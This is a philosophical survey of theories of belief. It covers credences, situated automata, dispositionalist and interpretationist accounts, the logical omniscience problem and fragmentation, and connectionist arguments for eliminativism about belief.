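Few beliefs are as firm as the dog's are here, so many theorists attach a probability to each possibility. A subject's credence in a proposition is the sum of the probabilities of the possibilities in which it is true. Suppose the dog gives 0.2 to possibility 1, 0.7 to possibility 3, and 0.1 to possibility 7, in which the owner is at home, the door is shut and the bowl is empty. Its credence that there is food in the bowl is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, and its credence that the door is shut is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. For people, theorists often link credence to betting. Someone with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. It is less clear how to get from credences back to plain belief. A person with a ticket in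 a big lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the question as open. Yet she believes that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower.

### Machines that carry information without sentences

Computer scientists have given the state-level idea an exact form. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, describes how researchers then usually thought about what machines know. They held that a machine knows a fact if it encodes the fact as a sentence in a formal language or could derive that sentence from others it encodes. This is close to the sentence-level account with its stored and derived beliefs. Rosenschein proposed instead to look at how the machine's state is related to its surroundings, an approach he called *situated automata*. Its basic definition is:

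*A machine in state s carries the information that p if and only if p is true whenever the machine is in s.*

"Whenever" covers every course of events that the laws of nature and the machine's design allow, not just what actually happens. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) illustrates the idea with a memory location that holds two numbers. The first is 1 if the entry is valid, and the second is a lower limit on the age of a person named Fred. If the machine works as intended, Fred is at least 14 whenever the location holds 1 and 14. The location then carries the information that he is at least 14, and also that he is at least 13, at least 12, and so on. If 18-year-olds can vote, a location holding 1 and 18 carries the information that Fred can vote. Infinitely many sentences may follow from what a location carries, but the machine doesn't have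 to store any of them.

The same definition explains how a whole can carry information that its parts lack. Suppose the value at one location carries the information that a book is in room 1 or room 2, and the value at another carries the information that it is not in room 1. Neither value alone determines which room the book is in. But whenever both locations have these values, the book is in room 2, so the pair carries that information. Rosenschein proves the general principle that a pair of locations carries everything that follows from what the two carry separately.

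A machine can carry information without being able to use it. To send a robot to room 2, some circuit has to respond to the two values together. Rosenschein shows that a machine with finitely many states can always convert the information it carries into a form it can use, but in the worst case the number of components grows exponentially. He and Kaelbling did much of this work before the machine ran. In their language Ruler, a programmer writes rules about how the world behaves and chooses which conditions the machine should track. A compiler then applies logical inference to the rules and produces a circuit that updates the machine's state in a fixed time at each clock tick. The finished circuit contains none of the sentences or inferences used to design it.

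This proves that a system can track complicated facts without inner sentences, at least where a designer can describe the environment well enough in advance. It works less well as a theory of belief, because beliefs can be false, as when the dog believes there is food in an empty bowl. A machine in state *s* carries the information that *p* only if *p* is true whenever the machine is in *s*. That includes the present, so the machine can't carry the information that *p* when *p* is false. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, therefore offer it as a definition of knowledge.

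Rosenschein and Michal Irani later developed a version in which a state only makes *p* probable, which allows for mistakes but makes parts harder to combine. For example, one component may detect a bird, which makes it very likely that the thing in front of the robot can fly, while another detects that the bird is a penguin. Given the states of both components, it is improbable that the thing can fly. Rosenschein and Irani had the designer set bounds on the relevant probabilities so that a programmer could again build the machine from separate parts.

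### Patterns in what a believer does

Dispositionalists start from what a believer is ready to do. Early dispositionalists hoped to define each belief by outward behaviour alone, but Roderick Chisholm explained in 1957 why this fails. A man who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if he wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep the rain off. Any accurate list of his dispositions would have to mention other beliefs and desires, which the definition was supposed to avoid. Most dispositionalists today accept this and no longer try to reduce belief to behaviour.

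Schwitzgebel's version also includes dispositions to have feelings and thoughts. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) uses the term "dispositional stereotype" for the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a given belief. His example in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted on seeing them and think less of a friend who wears them. Nobody could complete the list, which might even include wearing the dungarees on a date to put off an unwelcome suitor.

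On this view, having a belief is like having a personality trait. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do. Something in an extravert's brain causes these dispositions, but a person with a very different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted. People can also have only some of the dispositions that go with a trait or belief. A mother may insist that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but feel suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. A dispositionalist can describe how she is disposed to act, think and feel, and say that she partly believes he doesn't smoke, without looking for a further fact about what she *really* believes.

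Interpretationists also look at patterns, but only those that an outside observer could detect. Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. We take the *physical stance* when we use the laws of physics, for example to predict a diver's path through the air. We take the *design stance* when we assume that a thing will work as it is supposed to, and so predict that a jogger's pulse will rise as she runs uphill. We take the *intentional stance* when we attribute beliefs and desires to something and predict that it will act rationally. If Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on food, the belief that a hurricane may be coming connects actions that would otherwise seem to have little in common. For Dennett, having beliefs is just being a system whose behaviour fits such a pattern.

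A chess program can tend to get its queen out early even though nothing in its code specifies this. To predict this from the physical stance, an opponent would have to follow the electrical currents in the machine, and from the design stance she would have to work out how its many specific strategies combine. It is much easier to take the intentional stance and treat the program as *wanting* its queen out early. The pattern is real, since anyone who ignores it will play worse against the program. Dennett therefore accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs. Many philosophers would not, but they could still keep a state-level account by requiring a much richer pattern, one that extends beyond the chessboard.

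Davidson's test for belief depends on language. He imagines someone who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out what the speaker means and what she believes at the same time, using only her utterances and the surroundings. A subject has beliefs if and only if this kind of interpretation could succeed. A dog says nothing to interpret, so it has no beliefs by this test, which shows that not every state-level theory attributes beliefs to animals. Davidson and Dennett both accept that two incompatible interpretations might fit a subject equally well, and they think there may then be no fact about which is right.

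Lewis also thinks that rationality helps to fix what people believe, but for him the belief state is an inner state that typically, though not always, causes a certain kind of behaviour. He can therefore allow for a determined deceiver who would never reveal his real opinions, and for someone who is completely and permanently paralysed but has a rich mental life. The paralysed person is a difficulty for anyone who considers only behaviour, but Schwitzgebel can point to her feelings and inner speech.

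### Does a pattern explain anything?

In *Against dispositionalism* (2017), Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that dispositionalist theories are superficial and so can't explain how beliefs work. They point out that fragility alone doesn't break a glass, because something also has to hit it. In a mind, the event that triggers a disposition would be something like the activation of a representation. If dispositionalists reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition, they have to say what that is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum see no prospect of matching each belief to a kind of brain area, and they think the only good alternative is a mental representation, which dispositionalists wanted to leave out of their account of belief.

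Their most instructive evidence is a card-sorting experiment that Jerome Bruner and colleagues reported in 1956. People who had to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to make a pile of cards that were not diamonds and not hearts, though both groups should end up with the same pile. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of the beliefs. The slower group's belief about the task contains "not" twice, so when they see a spade they have to convert "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart". The result is awkward for Stalnaker too. With an ordinary pack, the two instructions are satisfied in the same possibilities, so his definition gives both groups the same belief about what to do, unless he adds a belief about the words of the instruction. A dispositionalist can say that the slower group is disposed to sort slowly,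 but this only repeats the finding.

Other experiments concern how beliefs affect one another. In a 1959 study by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, people spent a long time turning knobs to no purpose and then agreed to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Those paid $1 for this lie later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie but $1 did not, so the people paid $1, who believed they were decent, came to believe that the task had been fun after all. In a more recent study by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". A 3 shown too briefly for them to notice made them respond faster to an 8, but an 8 did not make them respond faster to a 3. We would expect this if the mind applied a rule to the form of the sentence.

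Schwitzgebel doesn't object to this kind of research, but he replies that it tells us about the minds of humans, or perhaps of mammals, and that an account of belief should also cover aliens and machines that might work quite differently. He imagines creatures with all our dispositions but a different inner architecture, and suggests saying that they "schmelieve" things. We would soon want a word for what believers and schmelievers have in common. That word would be more useful than "believe" or "schmelieve", because we mostly ask what people believe in order to know what they will do, feel and conclude. He also denies that "she did it because she believed it" has to name an inner cause. In the same way, a glass may break because it is fragile, and the slope of a curve may increase because its equation is exponential.

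That defends dispositionalism well as an account of what "believe" means, but it explains poorly why people sort cards slowly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum already grant that traits such as conscientiousness help us predict behaviour, but they deny that traits belong in a step-by-step explanation of how it comes about. The two sides want different things from a theory of belief. The experiments also support less than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude from them. The card sorters had just been given an instruction in words and had to remember it for a few minutes, so we would expect its wording to matter. A belief that someone has held since school might take another form.

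The sharpest disagreement that evidence might settle is about unstored beliefs. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2025) describes Cynthia, who has a few bottles of Lucky Lager in the door of her fridge. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, and so on. If such beliefs can vary in nine respects, such as place, brand and number, with ten options for each, there are a billion of them. She can't have stored them all, so a representationalist again has to separate stored beliefs from derived ones. Schwitzgebel sees no evidence for a sharp line between them and doubts that anyone could test for one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already proposed testing for the difference by measuring how long people take to answer questions. Other things being equal, using a stored belief should take less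 time than deriving a new one. They admit that other things often aren't equal, since recalling an old password may take longer than working out that there are more atoms in the universe than there have been presidents called Bush. Schwitzgebel thinks researchers could hardly separate such differences from the time it takes to understand the question. The test may be feasible with carefully matched questions, but neither side reports having done it.

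In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel imagines scientists finding the very structure that a person has if she believes that her daughter is at school, and writes, "That day, I abandon dispositionalism." But his comparison of belief with personality traits implies that this discovery shouldn't change his mind, since on his view finding the neural basis of extraversion would not make extraversion a neural state. The comparison fits dispositionalism better than the concession does. If he stands by it, though, no discovery about the brain could refute his account of what belief is, however much it explained about why people believe and act as they do.

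## Which account copes with contradictions and unnoticed consequences?

People have beliefs that contradict each other, and they miss things that follow from what they believe. Stalnaker's definition, on which a subject believes whatever is true in every possibility it leaves open, seems to rule out both. Suppose that *p* entails *q*, and that the woman from Perth believes that *p*. Since *p* is true in every possibility she leaves open, *q* is too, so she believes that *q*, however hard it would be to work out that *q* follows. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, points out the absurd result that anyone who knows the Peano axioms, a standard set of basic principles about the whole numbers, knows every theorem that follows from them.

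Necessary truths are a worse problem for the state-level account. They are true in all possibilities, so every subject believes every one of them, and even the dog believes that there are infinitely many primes. For Stalnaker they are also all the same belief, because they are true in the same possibilities. Believing that there are infinitely many primes is therefore the same as believing that 2 + 2 = 4. Contradictory beliefs are a still more serious problem. No possibility makes *p* both true and false, so a subject who believes both *p* and not-*p* leaves no possibilities open. Every proposition is then true in all the remaining possibilities, because there are none, so the subject believes everything.

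Names also cause problems for Stalnaker's definition of belief. Greek astronomers called a bright light they saw after sunset Hesperus and one they saw before sunrise Phosphorus. Both were the planet Venus. If a name stands for the same thing in every possibility, as Kripke argued, then there is no possibility in which Hesperus and Phosphorus are different things. Suppose an astronomer who hasn't heard that they are the same planet says one evening, "Hesperus is visible, but Phosphorus isn't." By Stalnaker's definition, he believes that Venus is visible and that it isn't, so he believes everything, even though he has only missed an astronomical discovery.

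### Stored sentences and incomplete rules

A sentence-level theorist can easily describe the astronomer. "Hesperus is visible" and "Phosphorus is visible" are different sentences, and the astronomer accepts only one. Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, worked out an exact version of this idea for robots. Each agent has a base of stored sentences and a set of inference rules. The rules may be incomplete, meaning they don't derive everything that follows from the base.

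*An agent believes a sentence if and only if its rules can derive that sentence from its base.*

Suppose the woman from Perth is planning a trip to Canberra and has stored two sentences, "Parliament is sitting" (*p*) and "If parliament is sitting, the hotels are full" (*if p then q*). Her only rule lets her derive each of A and B from a sentence of the form "A and B". Neither stored sentence has that form, so she can't derive anything new. She doesn't believe the hotels are full, and she sets off without booking a room.

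Stalnaker's definition can't describe her in this way. There are four possibilities, depending on whether parliament is sitting and whether the hotels are full. Her belief that *p* excludes the two in which parliament isn't sitting, and her belief that if *p* then *q* excludes the one in which it is sitting and there are rooms free. The hotels are full in the only possibility left, so by this definition she believes they are full. In Konolige's model, she would believe this only if she also had modus ponens, the rule that lets her derive B from A and "if A then B". An agent in the model can also store a sentence along with its negation without believing everything, unless it has rules that derive everything from a contradiction.

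Konolige assumed, however, that agents apply their rules wherever they can. If the woman has modus ponens and has stored a chain of a thousand conditionals, Konolige's model implies that she believes the sentence at the far end, although real people often lose track after a few steps. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) can avoid this because they treat the growth of someone's beliefs as a computation that has to finish, and they let the theorist choose the mechanism. They also show that, if the mechanism meets certain conditions, one agent can reason soundly about another's beliefs by running its own mechanism in place of the other's. But logic doesn't determine when the computation stops, so the theorist still has to specify that, and therefore which derivable sentences the woman already believes. A theorist who can choose any rules can fit any pattern of oversights after the fact, so the model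 explains an oversight only if there is separate evidence about how the subject reasons.

Sentences may also divide beliefs too finely. If the woman has stored "It is sunny and windy", her one rule gives her "It is sunny" and "It is windy", but not "It is windy and sunny", which hardly anyone would call a different belief. A further rule for joining sentences with "and" would fill the gap, but it would also give her "It is sunny and sunny and sunny", and so on without end. A theorist could instead count sentences as the same belief whenever they are true in the same possibilities. That would merge "sunny and windy" with "windy and sunny", but it would also merge the astronomer's two beliefs. We need something finer than sets of possibilities and coarser than sentences. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, criticized both kinds of theory for similar reasons and proposed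 a logic that separates what a subject explicitly believes from what is only implicit in those beliefs.

### Ignorance about words

Stalnaker replies that apparent ignorance of a necessary truth is often ignorance about language. Schwarz gives an example in *Logical omniscience*. A man walking around in a T-shirt says, "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit." He is sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't know which temperature the words "50 degrees Fahrenheit" stand for.

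The astronomer's case is similar. He believes that Venus is visible, but he leaves open possibilities in which people use "Phosphorus" for another planet. These are genuine possibilities, because people could have used the name differently. He rules them out when he learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus. I think this explanation works well for names, since the astronomer does learn that two names belong to one planet.

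It works less well for reasoning. Schwarz explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 whenever the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits *a* and *b* is 10*a* + *b*, which equals 9*a* + (*a* + *b*). Since 9*a* is divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as *a* + *b*. Schwarz says that his daughter already knew every step, including what the symbols meant. If so, Stalnaker's definition implies that she already believed the sentence about divisibility to be true, along with every other true sentence of arithmetic whose parts she understood, because the truth of such sentences follows from what their parts mean and from the facts of arithmetic.

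In another of Schwarz's examples, which doesn't involve words, he makes a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. He knows that the opponent's bishop can go to the crucial square, which replies he would then have, and how each would lose. He has all the information he needs to foresee the checkmate but hasn't put it together.

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) considers the objection that Stalnaker's reply gets the subject matter of mathematical beliefs wrong. Frege believed that every concept has an extension, roughly the collection of things to which it applies, until a letter from Bertrand Russell showed that his system was inconsistent. His mistake seems to be about extensions, not the word "extension". Elga and Rayo agree, but they argue that such a belief shows itself mainly in what Frege says and infers. Someone who believes there is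 beer in the fridge is likewise disposed to say so, although the belief isn't about words. This is a reasonable account of Frege, but it doesn't help with the chess player, who shows his mistake by moving a piece.

### A street, a railway and a neighbour

Fragmentation is a more promising way to explain how someone can fail to put information together. Lewis illustrates it in *Logic for Equivocators* with his own former beliefs about Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the first two claims implied an angle of at least 50 degrees between the street and the railway, which contradicted the third. Yet he didn't believe everything, and he never believed the conjunction of the three claims. Lewis explains that he had two overlapping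 belief states, which guided him in different situations. In one, he believed that the street ran east–west and the railway was parallel to it. In the other, he believed that the railway ran north–south and the street was parallel to it. When he brought the two states together, he concluded that both the street and the railway ran northeast–southwest.

Lewis counts something as believed if it is true according to at least one fragment. The woman from Perth could therefore believe both that parliament is sitting and that the hotels are full whenever it sits, but not that the hotels are full, if the first two beliefs belong to different fragments. The same approach works for maps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear how a believer with a single map could have inconsistent beliefs, but that a believer with several maps needs some mechanism for relating them, and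 that the maps will repeat much of the same information.

Fragmentation handles contradictions well but only partly handles unnoticed consequences. Whatever follows from a single belief is true in every fragment that contains the belief, however hard it is to prove. Anyone who holds the Peano axioms together in one fragment still believes all their theorems, so Stalnaker has to combine fragmentation with his point about words.

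Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, develop the idea by asking which information a person can use for which purpose. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack says at once that she's the person in 23-H, but when asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't remember it. A phone book has the same limitation, because finding a number from a name is easy but finding a name from a number is very slow. Elga and Rayo describe Jack with an *access table*, which lists the information available to him in each kind of situation. They leave open what in his brain produces the difference.

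Jack is a problem for sentence-level theorists as well. If he has stored "The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden", they have to explain why he can use the sentence to answer one question but not the other. They can describe how his memory retrieves sentences, but then the retrieval explains his failure, and a theorist who thinks he has stored the information in another form could give much the same explanation.

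An access table doesn't directly settle what someone believes. Most English speakers can spell "dreamt", but many are stuck when asked for a word that ends in "mt". Such a person has a high credence that "dreamt" ends in "mt" while she is writing the word, and a low one while she is working on the puzzle. If a high credence in just one situation were enough for belief, as on Lewis's rule, she would believe both that the word ends in "mt" and that it doesn't. If belief required a high credence in every situation, she wouldn't believe that it ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo reject both rules. They think we should attribute a set of beliefs to her if it leads us to expect roughly the dispositions that her access table does. This is sensible, but it makes what she believes depend on her overall pattern of dispositions, as dispositionalists had always said, rather than on any one set of possibilities.

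Schwarz objects that fragmentation is still too crude. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, but fail when they need seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. Information may also be in the wrong format, or hard to find. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, a reply to Stalnaker and to Elga and Rayo, distinguishes two reasons a thinker might miss a consequence. Its beliefs may be divided, or it may be limited in how it processes representations.

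### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, worries that fragmentation makes beliefs too unreliable as guides to action. If Mary eats beans every day because she thinks they will keep her healthy, her belief should affect her at every meal, not only under special conditions unrelated to beans. He proposes that a belief is always an answer to a question, and that it guides a person whenever she faces that question.

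In Hoek's example, Juliet comes home to find a note with a phone number that is smudged except for the last four digits, 6300. She recognises the number as Romeo's and goes to see him. When no one answers the door, she tries to call him from a phone booth, but she can't remember the last four digits. She could answer "Whose number ends in 6300?" at home, but she can't answer "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?" in the booth. Both answers contain the same information, but Hoek counts them as two beliefs, and Juliet has only the first. Unlike the access table, this account explains the difference by what she believes, and it applies equally well to Jack and his neighbour.

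Formally, a question divides the possibilities into groups, one for each complete answer, and a belief pairs a question with the groups that the believer leaves open. Seth Yalcin had already used such divisions to represent how finely a subject distinguishes possibilities. Stalnaker's example of William III of England shows why this helps. In 1700, William may have believed that he could avoid war with France. It follows that he could avoid *nuclear* war with France, but it would be odd to say that he believed this. If William distinguished only between war and peace, he did not separate possibilities with nuclear war from those with conventional war, and he had no belief about the difference. On Hoek's theory, people believe every part of what they believe, but not everything that follows from it, and the claim about nuclear war is not part of William's belief.

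The proposal does little for mathematics if all the possibilities are genuine ones. In every genuine possibility 221 is 13 times 17, so the question whether 221 is prime puts them all in one group, and nobody could fail to have the answer. Even with ordinary facts, the proposal implies that anyone with a view on a detailed question believes everything that follows from that view and bears on the same question. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal (2024), in *Idle Questions*, argue that Hoek's theory therefore has problems very similar to the ones it was meant to solve, and that it ties belief to action too rigidly. In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, they propose an account that also includes a subject's circumstances and the algorithms the subject uses. If that is right, a state-level theory has to account for how a subject reaches its answers, which Konolige included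 in his model from the start.

Other theorists keep a single belief state but add *impossible worlds*, complete ways things could not be, such as one in which 221 is prime. A subject who leaves some of these open doesn't believe every necessary truth. Schwarz asks what an impossible world in which his chess move was safe would be like. He can't have thought that the bishop was unable to move, because he knew that it could, and the same is true of every other step in the checkmate. The account also risks distinguishing beliefs as finely as sentences, which is too fine. If any collection of sentences can describe an impossible world, a subject can leave open a world in which it is sunny and windy but not windy and sunny.

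### What happens to probabilities

Replacing plain belief with credences doesn't remove the problem. If a credence is the total probability of a set of possibilities, then sentences that are true in the same possibilities must get the same credence, and every necessary truth gets a credence of 1. In an example from Elga and Rayo, Professor Moriarty tells Dr Watson that a bomb will go off unless he solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. It is clearly reasonable for him to look at the note, but standard decision theory treats him as already certain of the answer, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

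Assigning probabilities to sentences helps with the astronomer. "Hesperus is visible" and "Phosphorus is visible" are not *logically* equivalent, since no rule of logic takes us from one to the other, and he can give them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. It doesn't help Watson as long as the probabilities obey the usual axioms. These give every logical truth a probability of 1, and they give "A or B" the sum of the probabilities of A and B when the two can't both be true. Suppose that A and B are logically equivalent. Then A and "not B" can't both be true, and "A or not B" is a logical truth, so:

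*P(A) + P(not B) = 1*

For the same reasons, *P(B) + P(not B) = 1*, so *P(A) = P(B)*. Logically equivalent sentences can have different probabilities only if the theorist gives up at least one axiom.

Without any axioms, however, Watson could be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo show that requiring him to respect obvious entailments doesn't solve this, because he would then have to respect unobvious ones too. If A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ, then respecting each step means that *P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ)*, so he also respects the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ, even if it would take a logician hours to find. Word order also becomes a problem again. Someone who steps outside on a bright, blustery day might end up with different credences depending on whether the theorist describes what she learned as "sunny and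 windy" or "windy and sunny".

Elga and Rayo's solution is to give Watson several probability functions for use in different situations. Each obeys the probability axioms over sets of possibilities, but these include possibilities in which words such as "and" and "or" work differently, so he need not be certain that a logically true *sentence* is true. Moriarty offers him a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a long sentence is true. The sentence amounts to saying that it is sunny, it is windy, and it isn't both. At first Watson thinks it might be true. He then considers the sentence one part at a time, each time ruling out the possibilities in which that part's "and" or "or" doesn't work in the usual way. By the end he gives the sentence a probability of 0 and declines the bet.

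Elga and Rayo's model shows in detail how thinking can be useful to a subject whose beliefs are sets of possibilities. But it tracks which sentences Watson attends to, so it would need a different account of the chess player, who may not be attending to any. The standard is high even for Watson. In an example Elga and Rayo credit to Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player considers whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. If she correctly gives probabilities of 4/52 to an ace, 13/52 to a heart and 1/52 to the ace of hearts, the model requires her to give exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart" without further thought.

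## Does calling someone a believer imply separate inner beliefs?

When Juliet reads the smudged note and walks to Romeo's house, we explain her walk by her belief that the number is Romeo's and leave out everything else she believes. We supply the sentence that states this belief, so it need not be in Juliet's head. But if she went *because* she believed the number was Romeo's, that belief seems to have had an effect that her other beliefs didn't, and it is hard to see how it could unless it was a separate thing inside her.

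### Two reasons for one trip

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that folk psychology does assume separate inner beliefs. Folk psychology is the ordinary practice of explaining and predicting what people do from their beliefs and desires. In the paper's account, this practice takes beliefs to be "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing behaviour and other mental states. Ramsey, Stich and Garon call this claim propositional modularity.

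A state is functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose it more or less on its own. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else. A state is semantically interpretable if it has a meaning, which people use in folk psychology to predict, for example, that someone who sees a dog nearby will come to believe that there is a dog nearby. The causal role of these states matters most to the argument. Alice wanted to send some e-mail, which she believed she could do from her office. She also wanted to talk to her research assistant, who she believed was there. Either reason would have been enough to get her to the office, but we readily accept that she went only to talk to her assistant and that her wish to send e-mail played no part in her going.

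Beliefs can be idle in the same way. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both, and we normally assume there is a fact about which he relied on.

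The examples convincingly describe how people talk, but they don't require inner sentences. Sentences in Fodor's belief box would have all three features, but so would the items in the "semantic networks" that psychologists drew in the 1970s, where each remembered fact is an oval with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A psychologist can erase one oval without changing the others, or ask which ovals became active during a search of memory. Propositional modularity is therefore a weaker claim than the sentence-level account.

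### Sixteen sentences in one small network

Ramsey and colleagues built a neural network to show what a memory without such parts might be like. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each of sixteen sentences as a string of sixteen digits. "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111, where the first eight digits stood for dogs and the last eight for having fur. Ten of the sentences were true, such as "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have gills". A learning algorithm adjusted the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

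If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 16 × 4 + 4 = 68 connection weights. Each hidden and output unit also has a bias, a number added to its input, which makes 73 adjustable numbers in all. Many of these numbers contribute to every answer, and each one helps to store many of the answers, so no few of them are reserved for a particular sentence. In a semantic network, we could ask whether the oval for "Dogs have paws" was active while the system answered a question about fur. Ramsey and his co-authors think this question makes no sense for their network.

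They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". A semantic network would need only one more oval. The two trained networks differed in many places, and no single difference represented the new information. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because training a network twice on the *same* sixteen sentences, from different random starting weights, would usually also produce two very different sets of weights. Teaching the first network the extra sentence and seeing what changed would be more informative.

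In folk psychology, we group together all the people who believe that dogs have fur and generalise about them, much as doctors do with people who have measles. Countless networks could store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and his co-authors argue that these networks have nothing in common that we could describe in terms of weights and units.

### From a mistaken theory to no beliefs

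The argument has two premises and a conditional conclusion:

- Folk psychology takes beliefs to be separate inner states, some of which can be active while others are idle.
- Networks like these contain no such states.
- So if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs.

Eliminativism is the view that there are no beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues don't endorse it, because they think it is too early to tell whether human memory works in this way. Someone who is sure that people have beliefs could turn the argument around and conclude that human memory doesn't work this way. The argument also applies only if the network is a theory of the mind itself, not of brain hardware that runs a more conventional, sentence-storing memory.

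The premises alone don't yield the conclusion, since a theory can be wrong about something that exists. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus didn't show that there were no planets. Chemists, however, did conclude that caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat, didn't exist. Ramsey and his co-authors think beliefs would be more like caloric, because nothing in the network resembles them closely enough, but they admit that this is a judgement call.

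Stich soon changed his mind about this step. In *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), he asks how to tell whether the word "belief", as used in a seriously mistaken theory, refers to anything. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything the theory says about them, then even modest errors in the theory could mean that beliefs don't exist, and neither do most of the things science now talks about. If it refers to whatever its users were dimly in touch with, as William Lycan thought, then almost nothing could show that beliefs don't exist, and we could equally say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. Stich had once hoped for a theory of reference between these two. He now suspects that our intuitions about reference give no answer in such cases, which would make eliminativism neither true nor false. He adds that even if "believes" refers to nothing, we would learn more from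 this about the quirks of reference than about people. This seems a good reason to reject the inference, though it doesn't refute either premise.

Paul Churchland had reached eliminativism earlier by a different route. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he argues that folk psychology is a theory like any other, and a poor one. In his view, it explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory, or how someone catches a ball on the run. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and its scope has shrunk, since people no longer explain the wind by its anger or the moon by its jealousy. Learning is an especially serious problem, because if it consists of storing and manipulating propositional attitudes, it is hard to explain how infants learn to do that in the first place. Churchland expects neuroscience to replace folk psychology, including the concept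 of belief.

As Churchland concedes, these failures don't show that folk psychology is false. They may only show that it is a theory of something narrower, such as why people go to their offices. His later alternative to sentences is also more compatible with belief than he supposed. Matthew Brown describes it in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), on the Blog of the APA. A network trained to sort faces develops a kind of map with many dimensions, in which similar faces lie close together, and thinking consists of transforming one pattern of activation into another. This would count against the view that beliefs are sentences. But Lewis thought that a person with a map in her head could believe all sorts of things, so a state-level theorist could accept Churchland's picture of the brain and still hold that people have beliefs.

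### What everyday explanations leave open

Many critics reject the premise about folk psychology. In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan presents the premise's defenders with a dilemma. If folk psychology requires only that something in the head makes its explanations work, just as paper transactions can carry out an exchange of money, a distributed network could meet that requirement. If it requires inner states that are separate and built from parts, like the sentences we use to report them, a distributed network would conflict with it. But Bogdan finds no good evidence that ordinary people assume such states exist.

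His examples show how loosely our reports fit whatever is in the head. Someone can truly say that David believes the sand is hot whether David speaks English, is a small child or is a chimpanzee. We can say that a woman saw the boat approaching or that she saw that the boat was approaching, but nobody supposes that she has one kind of vision for objects and another for facts. Such examples refute the argument from grammar, but they have less force against Alice's case, which depends on what caused her trip and not on how we word the report. Bogdan accepts that some causal relations must hold between what David represents and what he does, but he doubts that they have to match the links our explanations draw between beliefs and actions.

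Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, concedes more. She agrees that folk psychology treats beliefs as internal causes, because "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" seems just as causal as "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". She also accepts something like propositional modularity, though she says beliefs don't really come and go one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. But she denies that states which are separate in folk psychology must be separate in the science that explains how they work. Geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, even though the gene's chemical structure may not be a significant unit for biochemists. Similarly, a belief could be a cause even if it was spread over a whole network and did not appear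 in any law about networks.

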